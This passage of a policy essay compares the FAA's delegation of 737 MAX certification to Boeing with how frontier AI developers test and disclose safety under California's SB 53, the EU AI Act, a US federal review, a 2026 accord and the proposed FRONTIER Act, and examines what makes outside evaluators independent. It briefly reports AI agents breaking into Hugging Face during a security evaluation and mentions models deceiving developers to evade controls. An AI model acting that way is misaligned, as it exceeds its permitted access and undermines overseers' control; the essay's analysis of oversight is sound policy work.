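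Meanwhile the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. An international review found that the FAA had first kept the safety documents on MCAS for itself and later delegated those too. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, the agency did not do its own detailed analysis of MCAS until January 2019, after the first crash. Several of its certification engineers said they had not seen a full picture of how the software worked before then.

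The House committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA, and attributed the agency's weak oversight to regulatory capture. The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained. AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that he found Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that gaps in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The committee's senior Republicans also stressed, in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, that the FAA had followed its process, which defends the officials who applied it but hardly justifies the process.

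### Engineering, disclosure and delegation

Boeing made engineering mistakes with MCAS that a manufacturer could make under any system of regulation. It let the software rely on one sensor, and it did not repeat its failure analysis after making the software more powerful. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told investigators that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

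Boeing also failed to tell the FAA about "the scope and potential safety impacts" of its changes to MCAS, according to the inspector general, whom American Machinist quotes in *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). Even if the FAA had delegated nothing, its engineers might still have worked from an outdated description of MCAS. The disclosure rules were part of the problem, since Boeing told the committee that nothing had required it to share the documents recording the ten-second test.

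At least four designees knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Delegation made this silence more damaging, because the agency would have had the result if its own engineers had held those posts. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA's own offices also kept information from one another. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general found that flight-test staff knew about the redesign but certification engineers did not. Bringing the designees' work back into the agency would not have fixed that.

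Boeing's 787 is a clearer example of delegation going wrong, because the FAA knew about the danger. According to G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, a colleague had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container. FAA managers left the decision to Boeing's designees, who rejected the enclosure. After two battery incidents involving fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

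But FAA managers could also make bad decisions themselves. On the 737 MAX, they overruled a large group of their own specialists and accepted a design in which debris from a failing engine could damage the rudder cable.

### The case for delegation

The FAA argues that the aviation industry is growing faster than the agency's resources. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said that certifying the plane had taken 200,000 hours. If an engineer works 1,800 hours a year, the 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office would have needed more than four and a half years, working on nothing else. The manufacturer's engineers also know the product better, and aviation authorities around the world delegate for that reason.

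Flying became very safe under this system. From 2010 to 2018, U.S. airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights. This is good evidence that delegation is compatible with safety, but pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to the record. The figure also leaves out both 737 MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft. The House committee thought the good record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

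The staffing argument shows only that the FAA could not do the work with the people it had. Congress could charge manufacturers a fee and let the agency hire several hundred more engineers. That would be expensive, and many of the best candidates would come from Boeing.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers since

In October 2018, the month of the first crash, Congress told the FAA to "delegate fully" certain functions to authorised companies. Congress repealed this duty two years later in the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

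Since January 2022, that law has required the FAA to approve each new designee whom an aircraft manufacturer selects (U.S. Code, *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*). Company supervisors break the law if they interfere with designees, and interference includes undue pressure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. FAA safety advisers now keep in contact with designees during certification. Manufacturers must tell the agency about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command. Before delegating findings on critical features, the FAA must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. If these rules had applied in 2012, Boeing would have found it much harder to keep the ten-second test to itself.

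Enforcement has been modest. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases in which the FAA accused Boeing of pressuring designees. Boeing stood to lose far more on the Southwest contract alone if the FAA had required simulator training. The 2020 law permits larger penalties.

In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general still doubted whether the FAA could spot the next serious problem among Boeing's designees. His report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, made 14 recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. The law also required an expert panel on Boeing, which reported in February 2024, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. The panel found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against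 designees, but some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

Boeing kept its authority over much design work but lost another delegated task, the final check that each finished aircraft is fit to fly. The FAA took over these checks for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022 (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026). In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month. The agency still renewed Boeing's general authority for three years from June 2025, after seeing improvements in most of the areas it monitored (AirlineGeeks, *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks*, 2025).

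From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks doing the final checks. In July 2026 the FAA said the two were reaching similar findings, and it let Boeing resume certifying all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

This comparison is better evidence than a promise from Boeing, but Boeing's inspectors knew which weeks they were inspecting. The FAA would have learned more by reinspecting some aircraft, without warning, after Boeing had passed them. The comparison also concerned finished aircraft, so it can show whether inspectors notice a missing bolt but not whether a designee would report a colleague's doubts about new software.

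The FAA is now extending delegation to the certification of pilots and mechanics, so airlines and training schools can apply to run the tests. In its guidance, the agency calls delegation "a privilege, not a right". It says it will delegate only where it has a need and can oversee the work, and that it may end an authorisation at any time.

### When the decision is still the agency's own

The FAA kept the power to decide, as the Constitution requires, and could have refused to certify the 737 MAX at any time before March 2017. But officials who did not understand MCAS could make little use of that power.

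A decision is the agency's own only if the agency understands the delegated work well enough to redo a sample of it. If designees wrongly accept one finding in twenty, officials who redo 60 findings chosen at random have a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. Random checks are much worse at catching a single disastrous error. If officials had redone ten of the 737 MAX's 91 tasks at random, they would have had only an 11% chance of picking any particular one. Officials should therefore concentrate on features that are new or whose failure could kill people, which requires someone to tell them what is new. Boeing's plan to present MCAS as part of an older system undermined this kind of check.

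Designees also need protection from pressure, and a way to contact the FAA without their managers' permission. A legal ban on interference won't help a designee who is afraid to report it. The FAA could help by having a say in designees' pay and by protecting them from layoffs for a few years after they raise a concern.

Finally, the agency must be able to take the work back. The FAA did this with the final checks, when its own inspectors replaced Boeing's. Design work would be far harder to take back, because 24 engineers cannot replace 1,500 designees. Boeing knows this, so a threat to end its design authority is less credible.

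If an agency meets these conditions, passengers have reason to trust a Boeing engineer's signature without relying on Boeing's good character. The FAA met none of the conditions for the design of MCAS on the 737 MAX.

### Secondment and changing jobs

A regulator can also borrow an employee from a company for a fixed period, which is called secondment. A Boeing engineer on secondment to the FAA would work at the FAA's offices for an FAA manager, so she could report a doubt more easily than a designee could. But if she expected to return to Boeing, she would have a reason not to embarrass it. The FAA could keep her off work on Boeing's aircraft, but it would then lose the knowledge it had borrowed her for.

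An engineer who leaves Boeing for good to join the FAA no longer needs the company's favour, although she may keep its habits of thought. An FAA official who hopes to move to Boeing has a worse incentive. His position is similar to a designee's because he needs the company's favour, but an organisation chart would not show this.

Research on whether officials' hopes of private jobs affect their decisions has produced mixed results. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied American patent examiners, many of whom later work for firms that apply for patents. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other likely employers. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers who had brought cases for the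 US Securities and Exchange Commission. On the whole, the prospect of a private job seemed to make these lawyers tougher, though some groups showed signs of leniency.

The difference may lie in what the future employer wants. A law firm that defends companies against the commission has reason to hire a lawyer who has shown skill in court, whereas a patent applicant gains directly from a lenient examiner. Neither study is about product safety, but an FAA engineer who hopes to work for Boeing seems closer to the patent examiner. A waiting period before officials may join a company they have regulated would weaken this incentive, but it could discourage good engineers from joining the agency.

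## What frontier AI developers prove for themselves under current rules

When a frontier developer's staff conclude that a new AI model is safe enough to release, they act only for their employer, and the release doesn't need approval from any American authority. By contrast, the Boeing engineers who accepted test results on the 737 MAX did so on behalf of the FAA, which could have overruled them.

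When a developer trains a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon, American and European rules largely leave the developer to choose the tests, run them, judge the results and decide who may read them. The rules differ in what officials can do if they disagree with the developer.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing how it deals with catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

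The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it reduces the danger and how it uses outside testers. The law sets no danger threshold and prescribes no test. By the day it releases a model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, including how far outsiders took part, if they did at all.

A developer must follow its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can sue if it doesn't. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A developer just above the revenue threshold takes in that much every 18 hours. Having to follow their own frameworks gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to 60 days of testing breaks the law if it stops after 50, but it would be much harder to catch if it had committed only to "appropriate" testing.

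Developers may also change their frameworks. Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that can guide an amateur through more than three of the ten steps to a weapon, and its new model can guide one through five. The statute appears to allow the developer to raise the limit to six, release the model, and publish the new framework with a justification within 30 days. Having to defend the change in public might deter the developer, but it would not need any official to accept its reasons.

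California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but it defines these incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. A break-in that hurts nobody would normally count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls and had thereby shown a materially greater catastrophic risk.

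The law does more to protect employees who know something their company has not reported. Staff responsible for managing these risks may report to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the developer may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Such protection might have helped the Boeing designees who knew about the ten-second simulator test.

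An earlier draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to make rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), the final version instead has a state department recommend changes to the legislature, so officials who find the law's definitions out of date must wait for legislators to amend them.

### What a developer may black out

Under SB 53, a developer may remove material from the documents it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't require any official to approve the redactions or compare the two versions.

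Some redactions are justified. Suppose a developer reports that in 12 of 40 attempts, a model gave correct instructions for the hardest step in making a toxin. The toxin's name and the details of the step could help a criminal. Readers need the numbers, which wouldn't help a criminal, to tell this model from one that failed every time. A state official with the full text could check that the developer had removed only the dangerous details, even if the public never saw the full text.

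The reports the state receives are also secret. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public-records requests because they could contain information that threatens public safety. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised yearly report on incidents. An outside researcher who wants to know what happened at a particular company seems to have no right comparable to the one Tweedale won to see the glyphosate studies.

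### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act. It required companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A court might have had to decide whether releasing a particular model was reasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that dropped this ban and brought it close to California's law. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and places an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

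Illinois followed with SB 315. OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the three states' approach into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### Europe's AI Act

Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

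Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others. Under the code, a developer defines levels of risk, decides which it will accept, and explains in a report to the European Commission's AI Office why its model meets that standard. Outside evaluators usually take part, although the code allows exceptions. The public may see only a summary of the report.

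So far this resembles California's approach, but the Commission has much stronger powers to check developers' claims. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, if the documents don't show whether the developer has complied or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

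The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

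Answers to these requests are still the developer's own evidence, though a false answer can lead to a fine. To produce independent evidence, the office needs people who can test models. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. If 40 of them tested models full time and a thorough evaluation took ten people three months, they could do 16 evaluations a year. For most new models and major updates, the office would have to rely on what the developer sent.

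### The federal review and the September accord

The June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review that gives officials up to a month before release to vet the most advanced systems for national security risks (Newsday, 2026). In August the White House showed the detailed framework to a few companies but declined to publish it.

According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), developers submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials keep them in high-security environments. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and the benchmarks may be classified. Models that anyone can download and run appear to fall outside the framework.

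Officials choose the tests here, so this process is more independent than anything SB 53 requires, but outsiders cannot tell how good the tests are. In a letter to President Trump on 9 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked him to publish the framework. Keeping the test questions secret may be justified, since a developer could train its model to pass them, but it is harder to see why officials should not disclose which kinds of model they test.

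On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

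Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already doing, or had already promised to do, some of what the accord covers. The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". If the company intends them to block only the most obvious requests for help with a weapon, the controls can pass the audit and still let cleverer requests through.

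Trump also expected the companies to police each other, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Each company has a motive to expose its rivals' mistakes, but it rarely sees their test results, and all the companies may prefer lenient standards.

| Rules | Who chooses the tests | Who runs them | Who judges the results | Who may see the results | If nobody objects |
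|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, the model for New York and Illinois | Developer | Developer, with outsiders if it wishes | Developer | The public sees a summary with redactions; the state gets confidential reports on incidents and internal use | The developer releases the model |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer, within the code; the AI Office for its own evaluations | Developer, usually with outsiders; the AI Office if it decides to | Developer, then the Commission if it steps in | AI Office; the public may see a summary | The model stays on the market |
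| US voluntary review | Federal officials | Federal officials | Federal officials, who cannot refuse a release | Officials; there is no public report | The developer releases the model after up to 30 days |
| September 2026 accord | Developer and the auditor it picks | Developer and the auditor it picks | Developer, its auditor and a board committee | The company; it need not publish them | The developer carries on |

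### A public decision or only a report

No California official decides whether a particular model may go on sale. Even if a developer's report is false or incomplete, there is no approval whose legitimacy could be questioned, just as there is none for a food ingredient that its manufacturer has declared safe. The Attorney General makes a public decision when suing a developer, but it concerns whether the company broke its legal duties, such as the duty to follow its own framework.

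The legislature made the public choice here, as it does when it lets companies sell a solvent untested, and voters can judge that choice. Legislators were open about relying on companies, writing into SB 53 that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

The European position is less clear, because the Commission has the power to act. Suppose an official in the AI Office reads that a model's safeguards failed in 12 of 40 attempts and leaves the model on the market. She has made a judgement about a risk to the public, and the people exposed to it can fairly ask for her reasons. But since she doesn't have to sign an approval, she may leave nothing in writing for them to challenge. The AI Office could fix this by publishing a short note after reviewing each report, saying which questions it asked and why it did or did not act. The note would also have to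 say what the office had not checked, because developers might advertise it as an approval.

In the American review, the government decides which models to examine and what to tell their developers, but outsiders cannot contest these decisions because the review is secret. Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls the review a "de facto licensing regime". That goes too far while companies can decline to take part, but some smaller companies fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" models. If customers do, the review will work like an approval without a published standard or a right of appeal. The accord contains no government decision about any model, although a president signed it.

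### Trust but verify

The case for California's approach starts from a lack of evidence. Singer, Bateman and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, describe an evidence dilemma. A government that makes detailed rules too early may be stuck with ineffective ones, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence needed for better laws. Because developers have much of the expertise, the state leaves the safeguards to them and asks them to disclose the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out this principle of "trust but verify" before the law passed.

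Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives developers' reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Readers can take these moves into account, but they can also check the report's argument against the statute.

The argument is convincing about flexibility. If legislators had listed the required tests in 2025, developers might now be running tests that every new model passes, or checking for dangers that matter less than agents breaking into other companies' computers. The argument is less convincing about verification. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but gives it no right to test a model or inspect the raw results behind a summary. The Attorney General can seek evidence when investigating or suing a developer, but only after someone suspects a violation.

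Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They accept that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. On that basis, a state can reasonably trust developers while it builds the means to check them, but this justification weakens the longer the state goes without those means.

### Who decides what "safe" means

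In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to US Senate leaders. They asked for mandatory independent audits and a law under which the government, "not AI companies", sets binding safety standards. They argued that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether companies follow even their own commitments.

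The signatories say experience has repeatedly shown that technology companies can't set their own safety rules, but they offer few details. A better reason for their conclusion is philosophers' objection to Raz that knowing best does not give anyone the right to decide for others. An engineer can help estimate a model's chance of contributing to a massacre, but if it is one in 10,000, the people who might be killed and their elected representatives should decide whether that is low enough.

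Developers also decide when to stop testing. A test for a dangerous ability shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, so a developer that stops early is more likely to get a reassuring result. Suppose a model can help make a weapon, and skilled testers have a 5% chance each day of finding the prompts that reveal this. The chance that they have found them is 23% after five days and 95% after 60. A reader who initially thought the model was as likely to be harmless as dangerous should raise her estimate that it is harmless to only 56% if five days of testing find nothing, but to 96% if 60 days find nothing.

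The developer can truthfully write that its testers found no dangerous ability, whether they searched briefly or thoroughly. It loses revenue each day it delays the release, and a longer search can only turn up bad news. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessment but doesn't require the summary to include how long the testers looked or how hard they tried.

Officials may not know enough to write good standards. After signing the accord, Trump said that it is very hard for someone from outside to get into such complex models. But a government could set the acceptable level of risk, or require developers to report the length of every test, without telling engineers how to test. It would still have to revise its rules often, because a binding standard that nobody updated could become worse than none if developers met it and did nothing more.

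### Evidence that a company did not choose to give

Federal investigators can get material that a developer would not put in a safety report. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A company can ask to have such a demand narrowed or withdrawn, but a court can order it to comply.

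Emails and test logs are often more informative than a report because they weren't written to persuade a regulator. Duball cites a *New York Times* article, based on company emails, about security concerns that OpenAI's staff had raised months before the Hugging Face break-in. The public learned of these concerns from a newspaper rather than through a required disclosure. Congress learned most of what it knows about MCAS from Boeing's internal messages, and the emails about ghostwriting at Monsanto came out in a lawsuit.

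Compelling companies to hand over evidence has limits too. The FTC looks for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe enough. Its demands can uncover test results that a company hid, but they don't help if nobody ran the test. They also tend to arrive after something has gone wrong, and employees who expect a subpoena may stop writing candid emails.

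The two sources of evidence work best together, because a developer's published claim that its testers found no dangerous ability gives investigators something definite to compare with its logs. The September accord might also become more than a moral commitment, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deceptive. Duball noted that Trump did not include the FTC when he listed agencies that would deal with the misuse of AI.

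### Proposals in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would go furthest towards checking developers' claims while still letting them release models without approval. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July, and it went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Under a proposed US bill, a new official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them every year. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether those frameworks are good enough. This outside verifier could see unredacted material at any time. Losing control of a model would count as a reportable incident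 even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use for up to 90 days after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and renew the order on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. This would be a public decision with published conditions, stated reasons and a route of appeal, none of which the present federal review offers. But the government would bear the burden of proof and would depend on the developer and its verifier for most of the evidence.

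The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also set a standard for safety, under which a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing an attack that kills 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, the expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple reading, a model expected to bring $5 billion in benefits would pass. The people who receive the benefits may not be the ones who die, and the developer would probably supply the estimate of the benefits.

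The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas, and its sponsors had the California, New York and Illinois laws in mind. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that an earlier draft bill could have displaced these laws too. The organisations that wrote to the Senate oppose replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. As written, the act is stricter than SB 53 in most respects, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But states could no longer respond if Congress weakened the bill or the department enforced it poorly.

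A Senate bill would give government reviewers 45 days' access to a model before its release, but it has not passed the Senate. If testers have a 5% chance each day of exposing a dangerous ability, as assumed earlier, extending the review from 30 days to 45 would raise their chance of finding it from 79% to 90%. Developers could also no longer decline the review, which would be a larger change than the extra 15 days.

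Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in some respects in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

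Sacks has a point that expensive rules can protect large companies from small competitors, and a chief executive's proposal deserves the same scrutiny as any other testimony from an interested party. But the power to block training would also let officials stop Anthropic from training. Legislators could reduce the danger to competitors by applying the rules only to the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does with its requirement for licensed verifiers.

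## What makes an outside AI evaluator independent

Many proposals for checking frontier developers rely on an external evaluator, a person or body outside the company that tests its models or checks its safety claims. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Illinois already requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and that the EU's code of practice asks for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". It is harder to establish that an evaluator is independent of the company than that they work outside it.

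### Six ways to depend on a developer

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer and owns none of its shares may still not be independent. The developer could decide which models she sees, limit her to questions about biological weapons, and strike a paragraph from her report. She might also have personal ties to the developer, such as sharing a flat with one of its engineers.

Independence has at least six parts, and an evaluator can have some without the others. The table compares a developer's own testers with three kinds of outside evaluator.

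| | Developer's own testers | Auditor the developer pays | Unpaid evaluator on the developer's terms | Public laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Developer | Developer | Donors | Taxpayers |
| Who manages the work | Developer | Audit firm | Evaluator's own organisation | Government |
| Who grants access and can withdraw it | Developer | Developer, within the contract | Developer | The law, if it gives a right of access; otherwise the developer |
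| Who chooses the questions | Developer | Developer and auditor | Developer and evaluator | Government |
| Who controls publication | Developer | Usually the developer | Depends on the agreement | Government |
| Personal ties | Colleagues | Former colleagues; hope of another contract | Often friends and former colleagues | Former colleagues; hope of a job |

A public laboratory looks best by most criteria, but only if the law gives it access. Even then, it may keep its results secret, as American officials do in their voluntary review of new models. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose, but a developer may find it harder to shut out a paid auditor with a firm contract.

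Developers also use reviewers less independent than any in the table. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the report's main risk assessment.

### The AI Office's scores

The EU's AI Office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, and on 21 October it published its response to their comments. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an evaluator should know the subject in which the risk arises, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

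Those words cover payment and management well, but not obviously friendship, and it is unclear whether a developer's right to edit the report would count as operational influence. The participants wanted clearer criteria for scoring financial and managerial independence, and the office says its views may change.

Scoring evaluators can show differences that the label "independent" hides, but adding the scores together can obscure those differences. Suppose the office gave up to five points each for financial, managerial and operational independence. An evaluator with five, five and zero would get the same ten points as one with four, three and three. If the zero means that the developer can cut off her access as soon as she finds a problem, her high scores for financial and managerial independence would do little to make up for that. Requiring a minimum score in each category would prevent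 high scores in some from offsetting a serious weakness in another.

The office chose the participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of them may later receive scores under the system they helped to shape. This gives them a stake in the advice they gave, although the office wrote the proposal and makes the final decision. The workshop also left out the independent experts whom the European Commission itself may appoint, as the Commission had explained in its call for participants.

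### When the audited company pays

Companies with publicly traded shares pay the accountants who audit their books. The best-known failure of this arrangement is Enron, an energy company that paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services in 2000. Enron collapsed the following year, after admitting that it had overstated its profits in accounts that Andersen had approved.

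Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect auditors and barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. The act also gave the choice of auditor to a committee of the company's independent directors, although the company still pays the auditor.

Research on whether fees corrupt financial auditors is mixed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that bought proportionally more consulting from their auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between these fees and auditors' warnings that a company might fail. They suggest that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs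 their wish to please a client. Neither study could show what would happen if somebody else paid, because the client pays for nearly every audit.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested ways to make pollution auditors more independent of the factories they audited. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution standard, and their factories went on to pollute less.

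The result shows that auditors can be much more honest when the audited company neither chooses nor pays them and somebody repeats part of their work. It doesn't show that payment alone caused the dishonesty, because the researchers changed several things at once. Repeating the work is harder in AI than in pollution inspection, where a second inspector can measure the same chimney, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model will deceive its developer.

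AI evaluators may also depend more on each client than accounting firms do. If clients are of equal size, an accounting firm with 1,000 of them would lose 0.1% of its revenue when one leaves, while an AI evaluator that serves five developers would lose 20%.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an oversight body for auditors modelled on the American board. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models or favour more auditing, so they too have a stake in the answer.

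Anthropic similarly thinks evaluators' money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government, according to the journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Neither kind of funding exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations.

### Who may publish what

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. On the lowest, Anthropic decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish anything. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still demand that they remove certain categories of information, but they may say publicly whether they thought the removal was justified. Evaluators on the top tier have similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

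In October 2026 Anthropic gave top-tier access to six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They have company computers and workspace in Anthropic's offices, but do not normally see customers' data, legally privileged documents or model architectures. Anthropic makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into a category it may remove, though METR can say how much access it actually had.

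A developer's veto over publication deprives readers of unfavourable reports, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from favourable ones. Suppose an honest evaluator writes a favourable report on 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. A reader who thinks a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous should raise her estimate that it is safe to 82% after a favourable report. The veto doesn't change this, because the developer would never veto a favourable report. But if the developer vetoes an unfavourable report, the reader can't tell whether the evaluation took place.

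If the developer can privately engage three such evaluators and block any report it dislikes, favourable reports also become weaker evidence. A dangerous model has a 49% chance of getting at least one favourable report, assuming the evaluators err independently, and seeing one raises the reader's estimate that the model is safe to only 67%. Announcing every evaluation before it starts would help, just as a register of studies helps a pesticide regulator.

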